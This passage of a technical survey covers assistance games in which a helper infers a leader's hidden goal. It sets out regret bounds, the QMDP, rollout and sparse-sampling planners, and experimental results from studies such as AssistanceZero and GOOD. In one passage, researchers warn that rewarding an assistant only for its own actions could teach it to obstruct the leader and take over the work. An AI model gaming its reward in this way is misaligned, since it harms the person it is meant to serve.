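and this is never less than 2(1 − p), or twice the chance of a rejection. The total information again cannot exceed the entropy of the goal, so half the entropy is the best possible general bound on expected regret. Whether the coarsened rule also achieves it for these leaders is a separate question, because that rule uses less evidence.

In the worst case, any fixed rule in the folder tree leads the leader to reject all three offers for some file, so an assistant that doesn't randomize can't improve on the limit of log₂|G|. An assistant that tosses a coin at each fork gets 1.5 rejections on average, whichever file the leader wants. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, find a similar benefit from randomizing in online prediction, a related problem in which a learner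 guesses a series of yes-or-no answers. With advice from several experts, the best randomized learner makes about half as many mistakes on average as the best deterministic one. The result doesn't carry over directly, because an adversary chooses the answers in that setting.

### Easier special cases

Fern and colleagues prove that the coarsened rule is exactly optimal for expected reward if the leader has only one acceptable action for each state and goal, assuming that the world's responses do not favour one goal over another. The leader then does the same thing whether or not the assistant offers it. An offer therefore cannot change where the leader goes or what the assistant learns, so looking further ahead has no benefit.

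If the world is predictable as well, a computer can quickly find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. It draws the leader's routes to all the goals as a tree and gives each end point a rank of 0. It then works backwards, giving each fork the highest rank among its branches, plus 1 if two branches share that rank. The rank at the start is the smallest number of rejections the assistant can guarantee. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

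The folder tree with eight files has a tree rank of 3. A corridor with eight rooms opening off it one after another has a rank of 1, because the assistant keeps offering to help the leader walk on, and the first rejection shows which room the leader wants. If all eight goals are equally likely, their entropy is 3 bits in both examples, so the entropy bound doesn't reflect this difference.

If several actions are acceptable, an offer can steer the leader, and looking ahead matters again. In the doorman grid there are at most two best moves from any square towards any goal. In Fern and Tadepalli's example, the leader starts in the bottom left corner. The best policy guarantees at most one rejection, but an assistant that starts by offering to open the door to the right can be rejected twice.

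When the world is predictable and the number of acceptable actions has a fixed limit k, minimizing the worst-case regret is NP-complete. The bound on rejections helps prove that the problem is in NP. For any one goal, the written-out plan needs to branch only after a rejected offer, which need happen at most log₂|G| times. The plan therefore has at most |G|^(1 + log₂ k) end points, few enough for a computer to check quickly. For eight goals and two acceptable actions, the limit is 64 end points. Minimizing the expected regret is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and Fern and colleagues conjecture that it is also in NP.

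### When help can do harm

Small changes to the rewards only rescale the entropy bound. Fern and colleagues note that if some bonuses are larger than others, the bound is multiplied by the largest one. A fixed penalty for each rejected offer also rescales the bound, because the proof works by counting rejections. If each rejection carries a penalty of 0.5 for annoying the leader, on top of the missed bonus of 1, the bound for the four folders rises from 1.75 to about 2.63.

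The bound depends on the leader never making a mistake, because a single unacceptable action by the leader permanently removes the true goal from the assistant's list. The same happens if the leader sometimes overlooks a useful offer, because the assistant treats the rejection as proof that the goal is something else.

No bound based on entropy alone holds when help is irreversible. Suppose an assistant can turn on the heating in only one of two rooms, and must choose permanently before the leader has done anything. The leader is equally likely to want either room, and each hour in the right room with the heating on earns a reward of 1. Compared with an assistant that knows the goal, every assistant loses an average of 5 in a 10-hour day and 50 over 100 hours, although the entropy of the goal is only 1 bit. Learning the goal later doesn't help, because the choice can't be changed. Fern and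 colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantees for general HGMDPs comparable to those they have for HAMDPs.

Even when mistakes add regret, an assistant can limit the total if it can stop making them. Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, analyse a robot that repeatedly receives noisy signals about a person's fixed goal, for instance from a brain scan. On each step it acts on the most likely goal, and each step spent on the wrong one adds an amount of regret between two fixed limits. They prove that total regret stays below a fixed ceiling, however long the episode, if every pair of goals produces different patterns of signals, but grows in proportion to time if any two goals produce the same pattern. The leader's coin tosses in the formula construction are an extreme example of signals that don't distinguish between goals.

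A leader's steps in a very long corridor can serve as these signals. If there are two goals and the leader steps the right way with probability q, Kim and colleagues' formula implies that the assistant's best guess is wrong on at most ρ/(1 − ρ) steps on average, where ρ = 2√(q(1 − q)). This limit is 1.5 steps for a leader who steps the right way nine times in ten, and about 16.5 for one who does so two times in three.

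With more than two goals, regret depends most on the pair that is hardest to tell apart. In simulations with four goals and signals that were always 50 per cent accurate, regret after 600 steps ranged from 22.7 to 162.6, depending on which goals the signals confused. Kim and colleagues also compare two methods of decoding one person's brain signals. Both were 35.1 per cent accurate on the validation data, but on new data their regrets were 11.3 and 108.8. This comparison is less convincing than the simulations because the method with lower regret was also more accurate on the new data, at 48.3 per cent against 34.7.

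Their proof assumes that the robot's actions don't affect the signals and that each wrong step causes a limited loss, so it doesn't cover irreversible mistakes, such as one that leaves a door locked for good. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees* (2025) handles mistakes that may be irreversible by letting a learner ask a mentor, at any step, to show what they would do. This changes the problem, because an HGMDP assistant can ask for help only if its designer includes questions among its actions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, changes the problem in a different way. It bounds regret over repeated interactions, measured against the best joint policy for both players.

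## Approximate planning methods and their measured results

An assistant often has a fraction of a second to choose an action, so it usually uses an approximate method to estimate each action's value. Fern and colleagues used three such methods in their assistants: QMDP, policy rollout and sparse sampling. All three can go wrong, in different ways, when the assistant could learn the goal by waiting or asking.

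### A choice between acting, waiting and asking

Suppose the assistant again has time for one job. Preparing the right room is worth 8, preparing the wrong one −8, and clearing the corridor 3. The rooms are equally likely, and the leader steps towards the chosen room two times in three. The assistant can now watch the leader for one or two steps before starting the job, but each step subtracts 0.2 from its reward. It can also ask which room the leader wants, which subtracts 0.5, but only on its first turn, before the leader is out of earshot.

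Clearing the corridor at once is worth 3. If the assistant waits one step, it is still only two-thirds sure of a room, so clearing the corridor remains the best choice. The total is then 3 − 0.2 = 2.8.

A second wait can change the choice. Five times in nine, both of the leader's steps go the same way, the belief reaches 4/5, and preparing that room is worth 4.8. Otherwise the steps cancel out and the assistant clears the corridor. Waiting twice is therefore worth

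5/9 × 4.8 + 4/9 × 3 − 0.4 = 3.6

Asking is worth 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, so the assistant should ask.

### QMDP

Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced QMDP as a shortcut for POMDPs in general. In an HGMDP it needs the assistant's belief and, for each goal g, the Q-function of the process M(g) in which the goal is known. The score of an action is

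H(s, a) = Σ P(g | history) · Q_g(s, a)

where the sum runs over the goals. The assistant takes the action with the highest score, watches the leader's reply, updates its belief and starts again. Most of the work lies in solving one MDP per goal, and a designer can do that in advance. After that, scoring an action takes one multiplication per goal.

The robot in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* reduces computation further by assuming that the person will stop steering and leave it to finish the movement. Under this assumption, the robot can often calculate the Q-values with a simple formula that doesn't depend on a model of the person, which let it adjust its help 50 times a second.

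QMDP's weakness is that Q_g describes an assistant that knows the goal. Averaging these values amounts to assuming that the assistant will learn the goal right after its next action, whatever that action is. In the example, waiting once and then preparing the right room would earn 8 − 0.2 under either goal, so waiting scores 7.8. Asking scores 7.5, so an assistant using QMDP waits. After the leader's first step, waiting still scores 7.8, so the assistant waits again. It earns 3.6 on average, less than half of what it would have earned by asking.

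A longer corridor with no limit on waiting makes the problem worse. The assistant would wait until it was more than 98.75 per cent sure of one room, because preparing a room scores more than 7.8 only above that level of certainty. This takes about 21 steps on average and leaves an expected reward of 3.7, compared with 4.9 if it acted as soon as steps in one direction outnumbered steps in the other by four.

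QMDP never underestimates what the best policy can achieve, because no assistant can do better than one that is about to learn the goal. The estimate is exact if the leader's next action reveals the goal. If the leader never strayed from the goal, waiting once would be worth the full 7.8. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* extends QMDP to two players and finds that it is exact when a single human action reveals the goal.

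*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* defends the shortcut for joystick control on similar grounds. The person steers all the time, so the robot gets evidence about the goal without seeking it. To seek evidence, the robot would have to move the arm to wherever the person's next input would reveal the most, and the paper cites earlier findings that people get frustrated when a machine treats them as a source of answers.

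### Policy rollout

Policy rollout replaces the Q-values with simulations. The program simulates one action by the assistant, then simulates the leader finishing the task without further help. It does this several times for each goal and averages the results, weighted by the belief. Fern and colleagues used this method to avoid solving the assistant's MDP for every goal. The computing time grows with the number of actions, goals and simulations, and with the length of the episode.

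Rollout assumes the assistant will give no more help from the next turn onwards, whereas QMDP assumes it will help perfectly. In the example, waiting scores −0.2 and asking scores −0.5, because the simulated assistant never uses what it learns. Clearing the corridor scores 3, so an assistant using rollout clears it immediately. This assistant does slightly worse than one using QMDP and much worse than one that asks.

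### Sparse sampling

Sparse sampling looks several turns ahead. For every action the assistant could take from the current state and belief, the program draws a few samples of what might happen next. For each sample, it picks a goal at random according to the belief, then a leader action that fits this goal, then the resulting state. The simulated assistant sees the leader's action but not the sampled goal, so it updates its belief as a real assistant would. The program repeats this from each new state and belief until it reaches a fixed depth, where it scores the end points with QMDP or rollout. It then works backwards, averaging the scores over each action's samples and choosing the action with the highest average at each turn.

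Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the computing time of sparse sampling grows as (kC)^H, where k is the number of actions, C the number of samples per action and H the depth. The time doesn't depend on the number of states, which is a great advantage when each state includes a belief and there are infinitely many states. But it grows exponentially with depth. With the five actions in the example and three samples for each, the search has 225 end points at a depth of two and 50,625 at a depth of four.

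Kearns and colleagues also proved that a large enough search comes as close as desired to the best policy, but the size required is far beyond any computer. For example, with five actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted error of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, their formula requires a depth of 79 and about 57 billion samples per action at every point. Practical programs search much smaller trees, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

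Here is how the methods score the first action in the example, if the search uses rollout at its end points and takes enough samples to get the averages right:

| First action | True value | QMDP | Rollout | One-step search | Two-step search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare A or B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear the corridor | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wait | 3.6 | 7.8 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Ask | 7.5 | 7.5 | −0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

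The assistant needs to search only one step ahead to find that it should ask, because the answer arrives within that step. Finding any gain from waiting takes a two-step search. If the assistant couldn't ask, it would clear the corridor with a one-step search and wait with a two-step search.

How the search scores its end points matters as much as how deep it goes. If it scored them with QMDP, a one-step search would value waiting at 7.8 − 0.2 = 7.6 and still prefer it to asking. A two-step search would choose to ask, but only because the assistant cannot wait a third time, an option whose value QMDP would overestimate.

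Using too few samples can also lead to poor choices. In Fern and colleagues' version, the sampled goal determines an action's immediate reward. With one sample per action, preparing room A would score either 8 or −8, depending on which goal was sampled. If both goals were equally likely, at least one of the two rooms would score 8 three times in four, and the assistant would prepare it without any evidence of the leader's goal. Averaging the immediate reward over the assistant's belief about the goal would avoid this.

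### Doorman, kitchen and folders

Fern and colleagues tested these methods on 12 computer science graduate students, each in a single session, and on simulated users. The doorman game had a grid of 49 squares. Only one door was open at a time, and it closed after one step. The researchers measured the share of the user's actions that the assistant saved, compared with the best possible route without help.

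People needed 339 actions with the rollout assistant instead of 750, a saving of 55 per cent. With QMDP they needed 435 instead of 882, a saving of 51 per cent. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25 per cent. One that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent, and couldn't reach 100 per cent because the user always opens the first door. The small difference between rollout and QMDP may come from the leader models rather than the planning methods. Fern and colleagues suggest as a possible reason that the rollout assistant kept updating its leader model, while the QMDP assistant used a fixed one.

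The kitchen game had eight recipes and six ingredients on two shelves. The assistant could open shelves, fetch ingredients, mix and heat, and could take several of these actions in a row. It could not pour, because pouring is irreversible. Both methods used the same fixed leader model here, so the comparison is fairer. Rollout saved 64 per cent of the user's actions and QMDP 54 per cent, although the reported margins overlap.

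Fern and colleagues observed that the rollout assistant helped more readily, while the QMDP assistant waited until one recipe was much more likely than the rest. This pattern would follow from how each method plans. QMDP assumes the assistant will know the recipe on its next turn, which gives it little reason to fetch anything now, whereas rollout assumes the assistant will never help again, which gives it a strong reason to act immediately.

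To test deeper search, the researchers replaced the people with simulated users who followed policies learned from the earlier sessions:

| Method | Doorman: actions saved | Doorman: seconds per action | Kitchen: actions saved | Kitchen: seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout, no search | 54.3% | 0.031 | 63.8% | 0.013 |
| Shallower search, one sample | 58.8% | 0.097 | 62.8% | 0.054 |
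| Shallower search, two samples | 59.7% | 0.35 | 64.6% | 0.190 |
| Deeper search, one sample | 60.0% | 0.384 | 62.6% | 0.170 |
| Deeper search, two samples | 62.3% | 2.61 | 64.5% | 0.995 |

In the doorman game, the largest search saved 8 percentage points more than rollout alone but took 84 times as long. In the kitchen, search made no significant difference. The doorman result may also overstate the benefit of search, because the search drew its samples from the same policies that controlled the simulated users. This gave it a perfect model of the leader, which no assistant has with real people.

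The times agree well with the formula of Kearns and colleagues. Doubling the samples should multiply the time by 4 at a depth of two and by 8 at a depth of three, and in the doorman game it went up by factors of 3.6 and 6.8. (The depths are 2 and 3 in Fern and colleagues' tables, but 1 and 2 in their text.)

The third test used records of 810 occasions on which someone had opened or saved a file, in a hierarchy of 226 folders. An existing program, the folder predictor, suggested three folders at the start and then left the user alone. Fern and colleagues' assistant revised its suggestions after every click. It also considered all the folders, including ones the user had never opened. These are the average numbers of clicks that a simulated user needed:

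| | Suggestions made once | Suggestions revised after each click |
|---|---|---|
| Previously used folders and their parents | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

The two changes together saved 10 per cent of the clicks. The older program had already saved many more clicks compared with the standard Windows dialogue, which took 2.6 on average.

Fern and colleagues concluded that shortcuts with little or no search suit this kind of problem, because people's ordinary actions soon reveal what they want. The tests support this for tasks like these three, but they barely tested QMDP's main weakness. The assistant could not ask questions in any of them, and in the doorman game it never had a reason to wait, because opening the wrong door was no worse than doing nothing. Fern and colleagues expected that a small amount of look-ahead would be enough to handle questions, and the example supports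 this, provided that the search doesn't use QMDP to score its end points.

### A helper with keys and doors

In 2026, Shen and colleagues measured how many steps their assistant saved a leader in a grid of locked rooms. In one example, the leader needs 17 steps to reach the red goal alone, but 11 when the assistant fetches the blue key and unlocks the blue door.

The assistant picks the subtask with the highest expected payoff, which for a subtask c is

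Σ P(g | state) · (C_g − C′_g)

where C_g is the leader's remaining cost of reaching goal g alone, and C′_g is the cost if someone has already completed c. Picking up a key saves the leader nothing in itself, so the program looks ahead to the first later subtask that does save something, such as opening the matching door, and credits the key with that. The calculation resembles a rollout, since it assumes one piece of help and then a leader who carries on alone. It also ignores how long the assistant itself will take.

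Shen and colleagues compared this method with four others in 500 layouts, 100 for each number of possible goals. One went for the nearest key and door. Another used the same payoffs but always treated the goals as equally likely. The remaining two committed permanently to the likeliest goal, either after six of the leader's actions or when its probability was 0.05 above an equal share. The table gives the average number of steps saved:

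| Method | 2 goals | 3 goals | 4 goals | 5 goals | 6 goals | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest key and door | 1.86 | 2.22 | 5.21 | 5.63 | 5.90 | 4.13 |
| Equal belief throughout | 13.29 | 6.34 | 12.06 | 11.06 | 8.20 | 10.14 |
| Commit after six actions | 11.44 | 6.84 | 13.78 | 9.81 | 8.08 | 9.93 |
| Commit at a threshold | 14.53 | 8.73 | 13.84 | 12.75 | 10.53 | 12.03 |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 14.42 | 9.89 | 17.01 | 15.88 | 11.57 | 13.71 |

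Without help, the leader needed 40 steps on average, and the new method cut this by about a third. It was the best method overall and for every number of goals except when there were two goals. In that case, the threshold method did slightly better and helped in more of the layouts, 77 per cent against 70.

Planning with equal belief in every goal achieved nearly three quarters of the saving without inferring the goal. Committing after six actions did no better, presumably because the gains from correct guesses and the losses from wrong ones cancelled out. The threshold method is also a rather weak baseline. With six goals, it commits to one at a probability of about 22 per cent and cannot switch afterwards. Shen and colleagues describe a layout in which the route to the red goal passes close to the green one, which leads this method to commit to green. A higher threshold, or allowing the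 method to switch goals, might have narrowed the gap.

The new method also failed to help quite often. It saved the leader at least one step in 65 per cent of the layouts, but in only 55 per cent when there were six goals. In the other layouts, the leader would have been as quick or quicker alone, even though the assistant, unlike the leader, could walk through walls.

The payoff formula used by Shen and colleagues counts only the steps that a subtask would save the leader, so a question would have a payoff of zero. Two subtasks that save the same number of steps get the same payoff, even if only one of them would make the leader's next move revealing. Shen and colleagues write that, as the belief becomes more concentrated, the helper "naturally transitions from information-gathering actions to task-advancing assistance," but the formula doesn't support the part about information-gathering.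 They later call the strategy myopic because it takes no account of how the belief will change.

The formula leads the assistant to hedge. While several goals are likely, the door with the highest payoff is often one that shortens the way to more than one of them. As the assistant becomes more certain of the goal, it turns to doors that matter for a single goal. It learns about the goal along the way only because the leader keeps moving.

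### Asking questions for what they are worth

An assistant that gathers information has to assign it a value. *Value of Information* (2026) defines the value of a question as the expected reward after hearing the answer minus the expected reward of acting now. In the corridor example, this is 5, or 4.5 after subtracting the penalty for asking. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a positive net value.

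*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to assistants that take requests in ordinary language. Its program, REVOIR, uses a language model to list what the user might mean, simulates the answers to possible questions, and estimates how much better it could act after each answer. On household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. Another language model simulated the users, so the study assumed how much questions burden people rather than measuring it.

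REVOIR also accounts for the possibility that the user will correct a mistake without being asked. If the corridor assistant could fix a wrong preparation for a total loss of 0.8, guessing at even odds would be worth 7.6 on average, slightly more than asking. In a question-answering test where users could correct the program with little effort, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that asking first often brought no benefit.

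Both methods look only one question ahead, so like the one-step search, they can miss questions that are useful only in combination. If the leader's answers were right only two times in three and each question reduced the reward by 0.2, the first answer could never change the assistant's choice. The assistant would therefore not ask, even though asking two such questions would increase its expected reward.

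### Robots that make people reveal their goals

The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* steers people towards critical decision points, where a person's next action would clearly differ depending on their goal. It scores a situation by comparing the probabilities of the person's next action under each pair of goals and adding up the differences. If the goals are two rooms, for example, the difference is zero in a side passage that leads to both. In the middle of the corridor, the chance of a step to the left is 2/3 under one goal and 1/3 under the other.

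The main test was a cooking task with 30 recipes, in which a simulated person and a robot take turns. For example, if the robot can't tell whether the person is making oatmeal or a parfait, it fetches a spoon, which both dishes need. This leaves fewer shared steps, so the person soon has to reveal the goal by fetching either salt, for oatmeal, or sugar, for a parfait. The robot finds such moves by searching four turns ahead and considering the five most likely actions at each turn. It scores the outcomes partly by how many recipes its actions fit and partly by how informative the person's response would be.

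The recipes took 18.7 steps on average when neither side wasted any. The table shows how many more steps each method needed:

| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Largest expected change in belief | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation, which doesn't seek information | 11.0 |

The robot that sought the largest change in its belief often did something too specific, such as fetching an onion when the person was making a smoothie. It valued information whether or not that information led to better help, while QMDP makes the opposite mistake of giving information no value.

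However, the rules of the task exaggerate the differences between the methods. Neither side could wait, so a robot that couldn't tell which action would help still had to act, and often added a useless step. If waiting had been allowed, the weaker methods would probably have wasted fewer steps. The simulated people also never made mistakes or changed their minds.

The researchers also tested each half of the scoring rule separately. A robot that only favoured actions shared by many recipes predicted the goal well but wasted steps by avoiding anything specific. A robot that only considered how actions would affect its belief about the goal wasted fewer steps but predicted the goal poorly. This is the opposite of what one might expect, and it suggests that much of the information came from the robot's hedging, which left the person to make the choices that revealed the goal.

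The same approach worked in a game of hide-and-seek, where the person isn't trying to be understood. The robot showed itself to make the hider flee towards a revealing spot, then kept out of sight to see where the hider went next. In a laboratory, it caught a hider controlled by one of the researchers after 27 time steps on average. A robot that searched at random took 39 steps longer, and one that only tried to get close took 24 steps longer.

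The tests with a real robot arm in the kitchen covered only two dishes, again with a researcher as the partner. The method needed one extra step to make a kale and tomato smoothie, while the others needed seven to ten. For a nut and chocolate parfait, it fetched strawberries and blueberries that weren't in the recipe and needed three extra steps, while the others needed eight to ten. A researcher who knows how the robot works is an unusually cooperative partner, so these trials can't show how other people would react to a robot that holds back specific help until they have shown what they want.

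## Goal sets that are very large, incomplete or changing

The list of goals in an HGMDP has to be short enough for a computer to work through, because the assistant stores a probability for every goal and QMDP also needs a solved MDP for each one. A list of eight recipes or 226 folders is short enough. But if the leader is designing a house, or planning a dinner and still making up their mind, nobody can write the list in advance, and it would be too long for any computer to work through.

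### Planning without listing the goals

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant for a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. The leader can see the plan of a house, but the assistant sees only what the leader builds. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each either empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. Both players can move, place a block or break one. They share a reward of 1 for every correct placement or removal and −1 for every wrong one.

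There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas the earlier studies that Laidlaw and colleagues cite had fewer than 20 goals. Their assistant keeps a probability for each kind of block at each location, rather than for each house. A neural network can produce all 11,000 of these probabilities at once.

Predicting each location separately loses information about which blocks go together. If the walls are equally likely to be all stone or all wood, the network gives every wall block a 50 per cent chance of being stone and a 50 per cent chance of being wood, just as it would for a random mix of the two. The reward is a sum over single blocks, which limits the harm. If an empty location needs stone with probability p, placing stone there has an expected immediate reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, whatever belongs next to it. The network also makes new predictions from the whole history, so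 after the leader places one stone block, it can raise the probability of stone along the entire wall.

Some work is useful for almost any house. The assistant can dig the foundation knowing very little about the plan, much as the corridor assistant could clear the boxes. But it needs specific information to add the final decorations.

The researchers first tried PPO, the trial-and-error method behind the ColorGrid followers, and the assistant built nothing. It had to learn both to predict the house and to act on its predictions from a single noisy reward, part of which came from the leader's own moves. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to stop placing them. The best version of PPO, which rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, built 7 per cent of the house. The researchers warn that this kind of reward could teach an assistant to get in the leader's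 way and do the work itself. Adding a goal-prediction task to this version lowered the figure to 3 per cent, so predicting the goal was evidently not enough without a way to plan with the predictions.

AssistanceZero adds that planning. It extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. Its network reads the history and produces four things: probabilities for the assistant's next action, an estimate of the reward still to come, the block predictions, and probabilities for the leader's next action. A tree search then uses them to simulate possible futures:

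1. The program picks an assistant action, favouring those that have scored well so far, that the network recommends, or that it has rarely tried.
2. It samples a leader action from the network's prediction and works out what the world would look like after both actions.
3. It scores the pair of actions by averaging their reward over the predicted blocks.
4. It continues in this way until it reaches a history that is not yet in the tree. There it uses the network's estimate of the remaining reward, and updates the average score of every action along the path.

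After many simulations, the assistant favours the action the search tried most often. Like sparse sampling, this search can find when waiting helps, but it avoids the noise of scoring an action against a single sampled goal.

During training, the program can look up the true house and the leader's actual next move, so the network learns to predict both directly rather than inferring them from the reward. An extra term discourages sudden changes in the network's predictions, to keep it from fitting the latest houses too closely. In a smaller test, removing this term reduced the share of the house that the assistant built from 25 to 18 per cent. An assistant with no memory of the history built nothing useful.

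The main test used 1,000 episodes with new houses and a simulated leader that imitated human players:

| Assistant | House completed | Leader's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, search switched off after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

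The last row shows that search was valuable mainly for training the network. By the end of training, the network could choose equally good actions without search.

With a more realistic simulated leader, AssistanceZero cut the leader's building actions from 245 to 179. Two assistants trained by imitation barely helped. One predicted what a builder would do next and acted when it was confident, like code autocomplete, and the leader still needed 240 actions. The other had further training on recordings of an expert human assistant, and the leader needed 241. Those recordings covered only nine episodes, so this is weak evidence about what imitation could achieve with much more data.

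Sixteen people then each built one house several times, in varying order: alone, with the better-trained imitator, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke the others of the same kind.

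### Goals that a language model proposes

Unlike a grid of blocks, a conversation doesn't give the network a fixed set of questions to answer. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines open-universe assistance games, in which the hidden part of the state is a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant satisfies. A leader might ask for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for 12, and say that it must be dairy-free only when asked.

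Exact inference over everything a person might want is impossible, so Ma and colleagues use language models to approximate it. After each round of conversation, their program, GOOD, proposes new sets of goals and removes those that no longer fit. A model then compares two sets at a time and picks the one that is more likely given the conversation. The chosen set gets two win points and the other gets two loss points. If the model rates them equally likely, each gets one win point, and if it rates them equally unlikely, each gets one loss point.

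The program treats these points as evidence about each set's true win rate. If a set has w winning points and l losing points, its estimated win rate is (w + 1/2)/(w + l + 1). The assistant acts on a set if the estimate is at least 85 per cent and its variance is low enough. Three wins and no losses are enough, giving an estimate of 7/8, but a set with one loss needs eight wins. The program also gives the assistant the less certain sets, so that it can ask about them.

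A win rate is not the probability that a goal is the true one, so the rates do not have to add up to 1. "Vanilla cake" and "cake without dairy" can both have win rates above 85 per cent, which makes sense if the leader wants both. But the assistant can't use win rates to calculate an expected reward. Instead, it gives them to another language model, which decides whether to act or talk.

The tests of GOOD covered grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and two kinds of programming task. Language models scored the assistants and also played the users, following written profiles such as a busy marketing manager who has a nut allergy and loves lemon drizzle cake. In every setting, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that worked from the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost per round. However, this comparison favours GOOD, because it takes the best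 of seven versions of GOOD but includes only one version of each rival. GOOD also scored much higher for interpretability, partly because the scoring penalized any system that did not show its goals.

Zhang and colleagues trained a language model, MindZero, to list the leader's possible goals with probabilities. It infers these goals from actions alone. In its household tests, a goal specifies which objects the leader needs, how many of each, and where they should go. The model is rewarded for explaining the leader's actions, so it could earn reward by proposing a goal that includes every object in the house, which would explain almost anything the leader picked up. A second language model therefore scores each goal for plausibility, and putting an apple in the dishwasher gets a low score.

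Zhang and colleagues write the helper's policy as a mixture of the policies for each goal, weighted by probability. Taken literally, this is the rule of sampling a goal, with the weaknesses it had in the corridor. In the household tests, though, a separate planner that allows for uncertainty chose the actions. These figures show how much faster a simulated person finished with help:

| Source of the goal predictions | Time saved |
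|---|---|
| Small language model before training | 2.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, a much larger model | 17.7% |
| The small model after MindZero training | 19.1% |
| The same, without the plausibility check | 17.0% |
| The same, proposing only one goal | 10.3% |
| The same, without the reward for spreading probability | 5.2% |

Tracking several possible goals nearly doubled the benefit. The worst result came from a model that could list several goals but whose training did not encourage uncertainty about them. The method's success also depends on the starting model, since another small model improved only from 2.3 to 4.3 per cent. With 12 real people doing four tasks each, help based on MindZero saved 19.7 per cent of the time and help based on Gemini-3-Flash saved 23.4 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

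Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, study a game in which a person and a robot arm build one structure from nine coloured pieces. Each has a private picture of how the structure should look from their own side. The result has to match both pictures, so each player is partly leader and partly assistant.

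The robot considers four possible pictures for the person, each with a starting probability of 25 per cent. For each picture, a language model predicts what the person would do and then judges how well the prediction fits what they did. These two steps replace the leader model in Bayes' rule. A planner, also a language model, receives the resulting belief as part of its instructions. It doesn't calculate expected rewards, and it isn't guaranteed to hedge sensibly. An ordinary program checks every proposed move and sends back impossible ones with an explanation.

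In a pilot with five graduate students, the task took an average of 5.2 steps when the robot estimated the person's picture and 6.4 when it did not. Average trust scores were 84.9 and 81.1 respectively, up from 68.6 before the experiment. With so few people, these differences are only suggestive. A third robot, which had learned by trial and error with a simulated partner, did far worse, and four of the five participants gave up on it in frustration.

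In simulation, that learned policy completed every game with the partner it had trained with, but none with a language model as its partner. Two language models working together succeeded in 60 per cent of games, whereas all five people had succeeded with the same kind of robot. The people probably did much of the coordination themselves.

### When the true goal is missing

After every update, an assistant scales the probabilities of the candidate goals so that they add up to 1. If the leader's real goal isn't among the candidates, the wrong goals share all the probability, and one of them can end up with nearly all of it.

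Suppose the leader wants a mop from one of the cupboards along the corridor, but the assistant considers only two goals, room A and room B. Its model of the leader gives a 1 per cent probability of opening a cupboard if the goal is room A and 0.1 per cent if it is room B. When the leader opens one, the assistant's belief in A rises from 50 to 91 per cent, and after a second cupboard it reaches 99 per cent. Opening cupboards is unlikely under either goal, but the update under Bayes' rule depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which favours A by ten to one.

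A low value of Z, the number that the update rule divides by, is a warning sign. Z is the probability of the leader's action averaged over the listed goals, and here it starts at only 0.55 per cent. If the leader keeps doing things that the assistant considers almost impossible, either the list of goals or the leader model is wrong.

A designer can build this check into the belief by adding a catch-all goal, "something else". Suppose this goal starts at 10 per cent and each room at 45 per cent, and the designer assumes a 20 per cent chance that a leader with some other goal would open a cupboard. One opened cupboard then raises "something else" to 80 per cent and lowers room A to 18 per cent. The assistant still doesn't know what the leader wants, but it has a good reason to ask or to do nothing. However, the 20 per cent is a guess, and the method fails if pursuing an unlisted goal looks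 like pursuing a listed one. For example, if the mop were in an unlisted room beyond room A, the assistant would treat every step towards it as good evidence for A.

A ranking method can pick the right goal only if that goal is among the candidates. Ma and colleagues measured how much this affects their method, using 30 multiple-choice questions whose answers stood in for goals. When the 20 candidates were rewordings of the printed answers, so that the correct one was always present, ranking them in pairs found it every time. Asking a language model directly for the most likely candidate worked about 60 per cent of the time. When a model had to propose ten candidates from the question alone, the ranking method was right only 33 per cent of the time, no better than the other methods.

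GOOD has an advantage when every candidate is poor. Its scores don't have to add up to 1, so the model can mark both members of each pair as unlikely, and none will reach the threshold for action. But a poor candidate can still pass if it beats worse ones.

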